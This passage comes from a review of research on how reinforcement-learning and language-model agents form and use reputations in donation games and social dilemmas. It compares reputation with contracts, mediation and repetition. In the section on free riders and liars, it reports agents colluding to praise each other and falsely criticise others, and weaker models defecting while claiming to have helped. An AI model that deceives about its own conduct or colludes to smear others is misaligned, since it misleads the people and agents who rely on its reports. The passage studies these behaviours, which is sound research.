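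The rating network learns from the effect of its ratings on other agents. After all agents have adjusted their behaviour, they play again, and each rater compares what it earned from each neighbour with its average over all four. It is also penalised for disagreeing with other raters. The printed formula adds up the four differences, which always gives zero, so the program presumably keeps them separate. Cooperation was highest when the penalty was moderate.

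Ren and colleagues also tested agents that could see reputations but whose rewards didn't depend on them. These were the shares of cooperative moves after training:

| | Mild dilemma (payoffs 1.1 and −0.1) | Harder dilemma (payoffs 1.3 and −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No reputations | 0% | 0% |
| Reputations as information only | 95% | 0% |
| Reputations also in the reward | 100% | 98% |

The 95% result is the better evidence that agents can build a working reputation system, because in that version they were not rewarded for having a good reputation. However, that version failed completely once the temptation to defect grew. *The Reciprocity Gradient* reports that the published code uses a different formula by default, which adds four times an agent's reputation to its payoff. Defecting against four cooperators gains only 1.2 in the harder dilemma, so a bonus of up to 4 would easily outweigh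 it.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the printed formula has its own drawback, because a good reputation magnifies losses as well as gains. A cooperator surrounded by defectors takes the full loss of 1.2 if its reputation is perfect, but only 0.6 if its reputation is zero.

Although the population was large, each agent met the same four neighbours in every round, so the agents were not cooperating with strangers. Each agent also made a single move towards all four neighbours, so it couldn't refuse one without refusing the others. The agents therefore couldn't practise the targeted refusal that the standing rule excuses. By the end of training, they rated defectors below 0.1 and cooperators much higher, which looks more like image scoring than standing.

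### Learning to rate from game payoffs

Song and colleagues rewarded their agents only with payoffs from the game. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to +1, and shares its ratings with its neighbours in a social network. When two agents meet, each does the following:

1. A gossip network combines the agent's own ratings with its neighbours'.
2. A policy network reads the combined ratings and chooses a move.
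3. An experience network revises the rating of the partner, based on both players' moves in their last two meetings.

During training, the program feeds the revised rating back into the policy network and adjusts all three networks together to make profitable moves more likely. The experience network therefore learns to produce ratings that help their owner choose well. Ben has a reason to rate Ana carefully because he will use the rating himself. His neighbours benefit as a by-product.

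Song and colleagues first placed one learner among nine fixed agents that cooperated only with partners they rated above 0.5 and added 0.25 to a partner's rating each time that partner cooperated. Leaving gossip aside, the learner had to cooperate three times with an agent before that agent cooperated back. It learned to do so, and the whole group became more cooperative as improved ratings spread. In a mixed group, the learner cooperated slightly less with partners that cooperated unconditionally, so it had learned to protect its reputation without necessarily treating everyone well.

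Learning the whole system from scratch was harder. In these runs, every agent was a learner, helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.3 and raised the recipient's by 0.5, and a few agents had most of the connections in the network.

| Agents | Condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All ratings start at 0 | 73% |
| 10 | All ratings start at −1 | 56% |
| 10 | Ratings start at random | 48% |
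| 10 | All ratings start at +1 | 38% |
| 10 | Ratings start at 0, and agents may send false ones | 47% |
| 30 | Ratings start at 0 | 40% |
| 60 | Ratings start at 0 | 34% |

Song and colleagues suggest that cooperation falls in larger groups because gossip takes longer to reach everyone. Groups of all three sizes had the same amount of training, so the larger ones may also have needed more training. Each pair met about five times per episode at every group size, so direct reciprocity could account for some of the cooperation.

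The learned ratings were odd. In Song and colleagues' summary of the rule learned in a fully connected group of ten, Ana's rating of Ben falls by about 1 if she cooperates with him and rises by about 1 if she defects. She cooperates when the rating is above −0.3 and defects when it is below −0.6. Two agents that start at zero therefore cooperate in one round, defect in the next, and repeat. They average 0.1 per round when each acts as both donor and recipient, half of what they would earn by always cooperating.

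Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. They checked this for an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule. The rule leads to a different result for an agent that never cooperates.

| Ben's behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defects once, then follows the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
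| Always defects | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ana's rating of Ben depends only on her own moves, so she alternates between helping and refusing whatever he does, and he can take her help every other round without returning it. By this calculation the rule is not an equilibrium. The summary simplifies the trained networks, whose output also depends on the partner's moves, so a defector might do less well against the real agents. But Song and colleagues report that agents with few connections always cooperated unless both players had cooperated in their previous meeting. That behaviour has the same weakness, because a constant defector would receive help every time.

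Neither rule distinguishes justified refusals from other refusals, and both look more like ways of taking turns than like any of the leading eight norms. The experiments show that private ratings can raise cooperation without a bonus for reputation, but they don't show that the ratings protect cooperators from defectors.

### Following influence through other agents

*The Reciprocity Gradient* calculates how helping Ben today affects what Dia gives later, instead of leaving the learner to discover it by trial and error. In its version of the donation game, gifts and ratings can take any value from 0 to 1, and the recipient rates the donor after each gift.

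Suppose Ana considers giving Ben slightly more. Her larger gift affects Ben's rating of her, the rating affects her reputation, and her reputation affects what Dia gives her. The chain rule multiplies these effects, so for each extra unit that Ana gives, her payoff changes by

−c + b × (effect of the gift on the rating) × (effect of the rating on her reputation) × (effect of her reputation on Dia's gift).

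If b = 10, c = 1 and the three effects are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is −1 + 2 = +1, so Ana should give more. If Dia ignores reputations, the last effect is zero, so Ana should give less.

Influence can also take longer routes. Dia's gift changes how others rate Dia, which changes what Dia receives, and so on. The method includes all these routes with one recursive equation:

ds(j)/ds(i) = ∂s(j)/∂s(i) + Σ (∂s(j)/∂s(k)) × (ds(k)/ds(i)).

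Here s is an agent's reputation, and the sum runs over every agent k other than i and j. The total effect of i's reputation on j's is the direct effect plus the effects that pass through other agents. Standard software computes this in one backward pass through a record of the whole episode. In a demonstration with three agents and three gifts, the calculation gave a slope of 0.0100 for one of the learner's parameters. Changing that parameter slightly and replaying the episode gave 0.0101.

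The calculation depends on how Ben and Dia respond to reputations, which a learner can't see directly. The learner therefore trains a small network to imitate each agent's observed gifts and ratings, then uses these imitations in the calculation. The imitations have to cover rare situations. Against two stern judges, the simplest version learned to treat good and bad partners differently in only one run out of three, because it had seen too little bad behaviour to model how the judges respond to it. A version that began with 100 episodes of random play, kept its models fixed afterwards and trained for longer succeeded in seven runs out of ten.

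In the main test, one learner chose how much to give its partners and how to rate them. Its partners were an unconditional defector and an agent that gave more when its own reputation and the learner's were both high. This agent gave 99% of the maximum when both reputations were perfect, but 50% when the learner's was perfect and its own was zero. The learner therefore had to earn a good reputation and also give this partner good ratings. This learner reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation. Three standard learning methods reached 69–80% and settled on giving the same amount and the same rating to everyone.

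The reward contained no bonus for good conduct, which makes this a cleaner test than Ren and colleagues'. But the other agents already had stable rules for responding to reputation, so the learner never faced the hardest form of the double problem, in which nobody's ratings mean anything yet. The main test had three agents. With up to 30, a learner facing stern judges still earned 93–95% of the benchmark, but it was the only agent learning.

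Against the stern judges, the learner refused partners with bad reputations and gave to those with good ones. It had learned to use a norm that excuses retaliation, which is easier than inventing one. The ratings it gave are harder to interpret. They rose with the donor's generosity, but the recipient is also the rater in this game, so excusing a justified refusal would mean giving a good rating to a donor who had just refused to help the learner because of its bad reputation. The published curves can't show whether the learner did this, because they hold its reputation at 0.5.

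### When partners never meet again

In the main test, the same agents met repeatedly within an episode. In a further version, each agent could give to each of the others only once. *The Reciprocity Gradient* predicted in its list of planned experiments that payoffs would stay roughly the same, but the learner's payoff fell from 99% of the benchmark to 79%. The learner still adjusted its gifts to the recipient's reputation, but it now gave everyone the same rating, whether they had been generous or had defected.

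The payoffs explain why. When partners meet repeatedly, a good rating from Ana raises Ben's reputation, and he gives more to her next time. When they meet only once, Ben makes his only gift before Ana rates him, so her rating can benefit her only by changing how other agents treat her. In this test, the only other agent was an unconditional defector. With single meetings, the learning signal for ratings was a fifth as strong.

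In a larger population, the benefit could return to Ana through more indirect routes, but each would probably return only a small share of it. Song and colleagues' agents have a stronger reason to form accurate ratings, because they use them when they meet the same partner again. That reason also disappears if partners never meet again.

The learner could still use reputations here because the two fixed agents kept rating by their norm. If they had also been learners with the same weak incentive, their ratings would probably have become constant too, and no agent would have had a reputational reason to help.

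## How do language-model agents judge and use reputations?

Reinforcement learners have to discover what a rating means, whereas language models have already learned from human writing how people talk about trust, gossip and revenge, so they can respond to a stranger's record in their first game. But their responses may not sustain cooperation, and the models may not excuse an agent that refuses to help a defector.

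### Strategies handed down between generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran a donation game among twelve copies of one language model. Each agent started with 10 units. Donors chose how much to give, and recipients received twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles for 12 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Each generation went through the same steps:

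1. Each new agent wrote a one-sentence strategy.
2. Before giving, a donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given to its last partner, what share that partner had given in the round before, and one further step back along the chain.
3. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own versions.

Over the ten generations, a population could learn only through these inherited instructions.

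The researchers ran each of three models five times. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated more with each generation, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable trend, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by newer ones, so this ranking is out of date. The method is still useful for testing whether a population can improve its own rules for using a ledger.

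Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by agents' final resources, which exaggerate differences in generosity because gifts compound. Agents finish with an average of about 394 units if every donor gives half of what it has, about 5,400 if every donor gives 80%, and 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

Three of the five Claude runs succeeded. In those three, first-generation donors gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity, much as reinforcement learners need enough discriminators to reach a tipping point. But with five runs, the two least generous starts would coincide with the two failures by chance one time in ten.

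The paper also states that no agent met the same partner twice, which can't be quite right. Because agents alternated roles, each one could meet only the six agents in the opposite role, but played 12 rounds. Donors had no list of their own past meetings, though, so direct reciprocity probably had little influence.

### Context as an excuse or as a warning

An observer can recognise justified retaliation from the chain of past gifts. If Cem gave Ana little, a donor who meets Cem can check whether Ana had been stingy herself. Vallinder and Hughes chose this amount of information as the minimum that would allow a norm of recognising justified retaliation to emerge.

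With the chain cut to one step, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. The paper suggests that the extra steps may let agents use more complex norms, or may simply tell an agent how generous the population is.

The sample strategies in the paper fit the second explanation better. One tenth-generation Claude agent gave a weighted average of the three gifts in the chain, with weights of 76%, 19% and 5%, plus 19 percentage points. Suppose Cem gave Ana 30% of his resources and the third gift was 50%. If Ana had given 80%, this agent gives Cem about 60%. If Ana had given nothing, it gives him about 44%. Cem therefore receives less for being stingy to a stingy partner than to a generous one, whereas under the standing rule Ana's stinginess would have excused his.

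The same strategy has a separate rule for recipients who gave less than 24%, and that rule does not depend on the partner's conduct. A tenth-generation GPT-4o agent also gave less if anyone in the chain had given below 25%. Under both strategies, a partner's bad conduct counts against the recipient, but these are single examples, and other agents may have reasoned differently.

### A punishment option that Claude agents hardly used

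In another version, a donor could pay x units to take 2x from the recipient.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Change in final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Substantial increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Small increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Substantial decrease |

The five Claude runs contained about 7,200 encounters, counting both games that each generation played, so Claude agents punished only about four times. Those few penalties can hardly explain the increase. The threat of punishment might explain it, because the prompt warned agents that others could punish them too. That would match Kim and Murase's model, where punishment deters defection and agents rarely carry it out. The increase could also be due to chance, since the Claude runs varied a great deal.

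The Gemini result is harder to interpret because the published figures don't show whom the agents punished. Only the richest half survived each generation, so an agent could improve its rank by spending 1 unit to take 2 from a generous rival. Some of what Vallinder and Hughes count as punishment may have been attempts to get ahead of rivals in this way.

### The norms that models apply

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether language models excuse retaliation. They gave 21 models short stories in which a donor helped or refused a recipient. Each prompt included the model's prior opinion of the recipient, good or bad, and asked the model to judge the donor. They varied the names, the wording and the kind of help to produce 43,200 prompts, 10,800 for each of the four cases in which a donor helps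 or refuses a good or bad recipient.

All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. They disagreed about bad recipients.

| Model | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Nearest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Good | Bad | Image scoring |
| Llama 2 13B, Gemma 2 9B | Good | Mixed | Between image scoring and simple standing |
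| GPT-4o | Good | Mostly good | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Stern judging |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B | Mixed | Mostly bad | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | None |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B most clearly excused refusing to help a bad recipient. In most model families, newer and larger models were more willing to excuse this refusal than older and smaller ones, but Gemma showed the opposite trend. Most models also approved of helping a bad recipient, as did participants in the Japanese scenario experiments.

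A developer's general approach to ethics doesn't seem to determine which norm its models apply. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the same company but judged these stories very differently. Nearly all the models gave somewhat different verdicts depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and the situation affected their verdicts more. They were less certain about a vague request for help than about a request for money to buy food. A ledger that relied on one of these models could give two agents different reputations for the same act.

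### What those norms would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who adopt a language model's verdicts and copy strategies that earn more. With b/c = 5, 1% error rates and shared labels, people helped in 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the models' norms fell between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B's came close to the maximum.

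Small departures from a norm can greatly affect cooperation. GPT-4o's verdicts resembled simple standing when the recipient was bad, but the model sometimes also approved of refusing to help good recipients. That weakens the incentive to help anyone, and cooperation under its norm was low.

The order of the models changed when each simulated person kept a private list instead of sharing one. Llama 3.3 70B's norm led to almost no cooperation, as stern judging did in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm kept cooperation at a moderate level, because observers who judge only the act don't need to agree about the recipient.

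The researchers also tried to change the norms of four models by adding instructions to the prompt. Telling a model that its verdicts could influence others and that its goal was to maximise cooperation moved all four towards image scoring. This change would help cooperation with private lists, but with shared labels image scoring sustains less cooperation than simple standing, so a model that follows the instruction may reduce cooperation. Asking models to imagine themselves in the donor's place had no consistent effect. It made Phi-4 more willing to excuse refusals but moved Llama 3.1 8B towards shunning.

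These results concern models as judges of other people's conduct. The simulated people always adopt the model's verdict, and the models never decide whether to help anyone themselves.

### Gossip in full sentences

A verdict of good or bad leaves out the reasons for it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests a ledger called ALIGN, in which language-model agents write entries in ordinary prose. After each encounter in the donation game, the recipient publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Before acting, an agent reviews the public log of these messages and its own private experience. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff.

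Under this arrangement, when Cem refuses to help Ana because she is a defector, Ana writes the entry about him. Readers can learn that his refusal was justified only from earlier messages about her, or from Cem himself if the system lets donors report on themselves.

The paper proves that public gossip can support cooperation in an endless game if the discount factor γ is at least c/b, much the same condition as Geng and colleagues found for reinforcement learners. In one such equilibrium, recipients report truthfully and donors refuse anyone reported as a defector. Donors must be able to refuse them without being marked as defectors themselves, or the objection to image scoring applies here too. Without gossip, or when everyone knows which round is the last, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Universal defection is still an equilibrium with gossip, so the theorem doesn't predict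 whether language models will cooperate.

The experiments used eight models, with five runs of each. The prompts described the game as endless and matched agents so that no pair met twice. These were the shares of encounters in which donors helped:

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
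| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The runs behind the three lowest averages in the right-hand column varied widely, with some populations cooperating well and others largely failing to.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

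Earlier studies found that models trained to reason at length were less cooperative in social dilemmas. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* argues that these models are more sensitive to incentives. In its experiments, reasoning models defected when cooperation could not benefit them and cooperated when gossip made it worthwhile. They also cooperated more as the discount factor rose. Some chat models cooperated even when the game had a known end.

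The table supports only part of this contrast. With gossip, the four chat models averaged 87% cooperation and the four reasoning models 85%. Without gossip, two of the chat models never cooperated either, so most of the difference comes from GPT-4o Mini. But after a defection, reasoning models mostly wrote messages criticising the defector, while chat models mostly wrote neutral ones, which give later donors less reason to refuse the defector.

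Later evidence suggests that a model's age matters at least as much as its type. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in one-off social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on or off, almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. GPT-4o was also the model whose societies became less generous in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, so how readily a model helps strangers in a single game poorly predicts how a population will behave over generations.

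### Free riders and liars

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also added hostile agents to the populations. One always defected and never sent messages. The other agents in its population helped it less as reports of its behaviour accumulated, but it could exploit partners until the log contained enough complaints.

A harder test added two conspirators who always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the conspirators. The ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience and gave less weight to reports that didn't fit. An agent that has never met Ana or her accusers can't make this comparison and can only look for inconsistencies in the log.

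In another test, donors could publish false accounts of their own conduct. The stronger reasoning models stayed mostly honest and cooperative, while weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have helped, which eventually reduced their own payoffs.

### Reputation compared with other remedies

None of these experiments shows how well a ledger works compared with other remedies. Tewolde and colleagues tested several remedies on the same models and games, instructing every agent to maximise its own points. With repetition, agents kept the same partners. With mediation, they could delegate their move to a third party that would cooperate only if enough others also delegated. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's move.

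Two versions used reputation, with new partners each round. "Reputation−" showed a partner's last three rounds. "Reputation+" also showed the recent history of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' own partners.

The agents played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0%, the payoff if everyone defects, to 100%, the payoff if everyone cooperates.

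| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation+ | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation− | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Reputation did worse than repetition, mediation and contracts in every game, though it recovered a good part of the possible gain in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned most. The other three mechanisms then all reached at least 99% of the possible gain. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation because agents faced a changing mix of partners, so nobody knows whether switching models would have improved its results too.

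Reputation did best in a further game, a stag hunt that the researchers used as a check. Agents averaged 4.96 out of 5 points with Reputation−, compared with 4.79 under repetition, 4.33 under contracts and 3.67 without any remedy. In a stag hunt, an agent wants to cooperate whenever its partner will, so a record only has to predict the partner's next move. The result fits Clark and colleagues' finding that simple records work well in games where defecting against a cooperator brings little gain.

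### Why reputation did less well

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating took 1 point from an agent and gave its partner 2. A game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and a defection stayed on the record for three rounds. If partners cooperated less often with any agent that had a defection on record, a defector would expect to lose 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51), or 3.9 points, multiplied by the drop in its partners' cooperation rate. An agent would therefore score more by cooperating as long as agents with clean records received help at least 26 percentage points more often than agents with a recorded defection.

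The models punished defection but evidently did little to reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Timing may explain part of this gap, since partners have no history only in the opening round, before anyone has had a bad experience.

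In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected in 50–100% of their first moves. The ledger recorded these defections, which gave later partners a reason to defect too. Because agents met new partners each round, defection spread, whereas two agents who keep meeting can resolve such a conflict between themselves.

Agents did worse with the added context of Reputation+, although in theory it is the stronger system because it lets them apply standing and excuse a justified defection. The history went back only three rounds, so an agent could not always tell whether an old defection was justified, and the longer record gave it more text to interpret. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, while an agent given a history must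 work out what past moves predict and how to respond. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of the explanations for their decisions and never appealed to reciprocity.

Tewolde also points out that the agents had no way to agree on a norm. The ledger only listed events, and each agent had to judge them for itself, so one might see a justified refusal where another saw a defection. ALIGN's messages include the writer's judgement, which may partly explain its better results. The two studies also differ in their payoffs, and the CoopEval agents had to deal with several different models at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the messages.

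Agents in the two studies responded in opposite ways when the future mattered more. Cooperation in ALIGN rose with the discount factor, but in the prisoner's dilemma with Reputation−, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. A higher chance of another round should make a good record more valuable, so these agents were probably not weighing future rewards as the theory assumes.

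Tewolde cautions that the study compares particular implementations, so another form of reputation could rank higher. An obvious candidate is a version that supplies verdicts under a stated norm.

### What the records reveal about retaliation

These studies give agents very different ledgers, and each can answer a different question about retaliation.

| Study | What an agent sees | What the results show about retaliation |
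|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Amounts given, up to three steps back | How often agents paid to punish, but not whom |
| Pires and colleagues | One act and a verdict on the recipient | Whether a model says that a refusal is excusable |
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Written messages with a tone | Agents withhold help from persistent defectors |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Past moves, with or without the partners' histories | Agents defect against recent defectors |

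Language-model agents clearly withhold cooperation from defectors. There is little evidence on whether they treat an agent who refused to help a defector better than one who refused to help a reliable helper. Pires and colleagues asked models for an opinion, but a model that excuses a character in a story for refusing to help a defector might still refuse to help that character when helping would lower its own payoff.

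The other experiments could supply the missing test by comparing how often agents help two partners whose records differ only in whom they once refused, a known defector or a reliable helper. Reputation+ and the chains of past gifts already contain such cases, but the published results don't report them separately.

There is even less evidence about costly punishment. Language models could harm each other only in the simulated hunter-gatherer society, where agents could rob and fight, and in Vallinder and Hughes's study, which used models from 2024. The newest models in any of these experiments date from late 2025.
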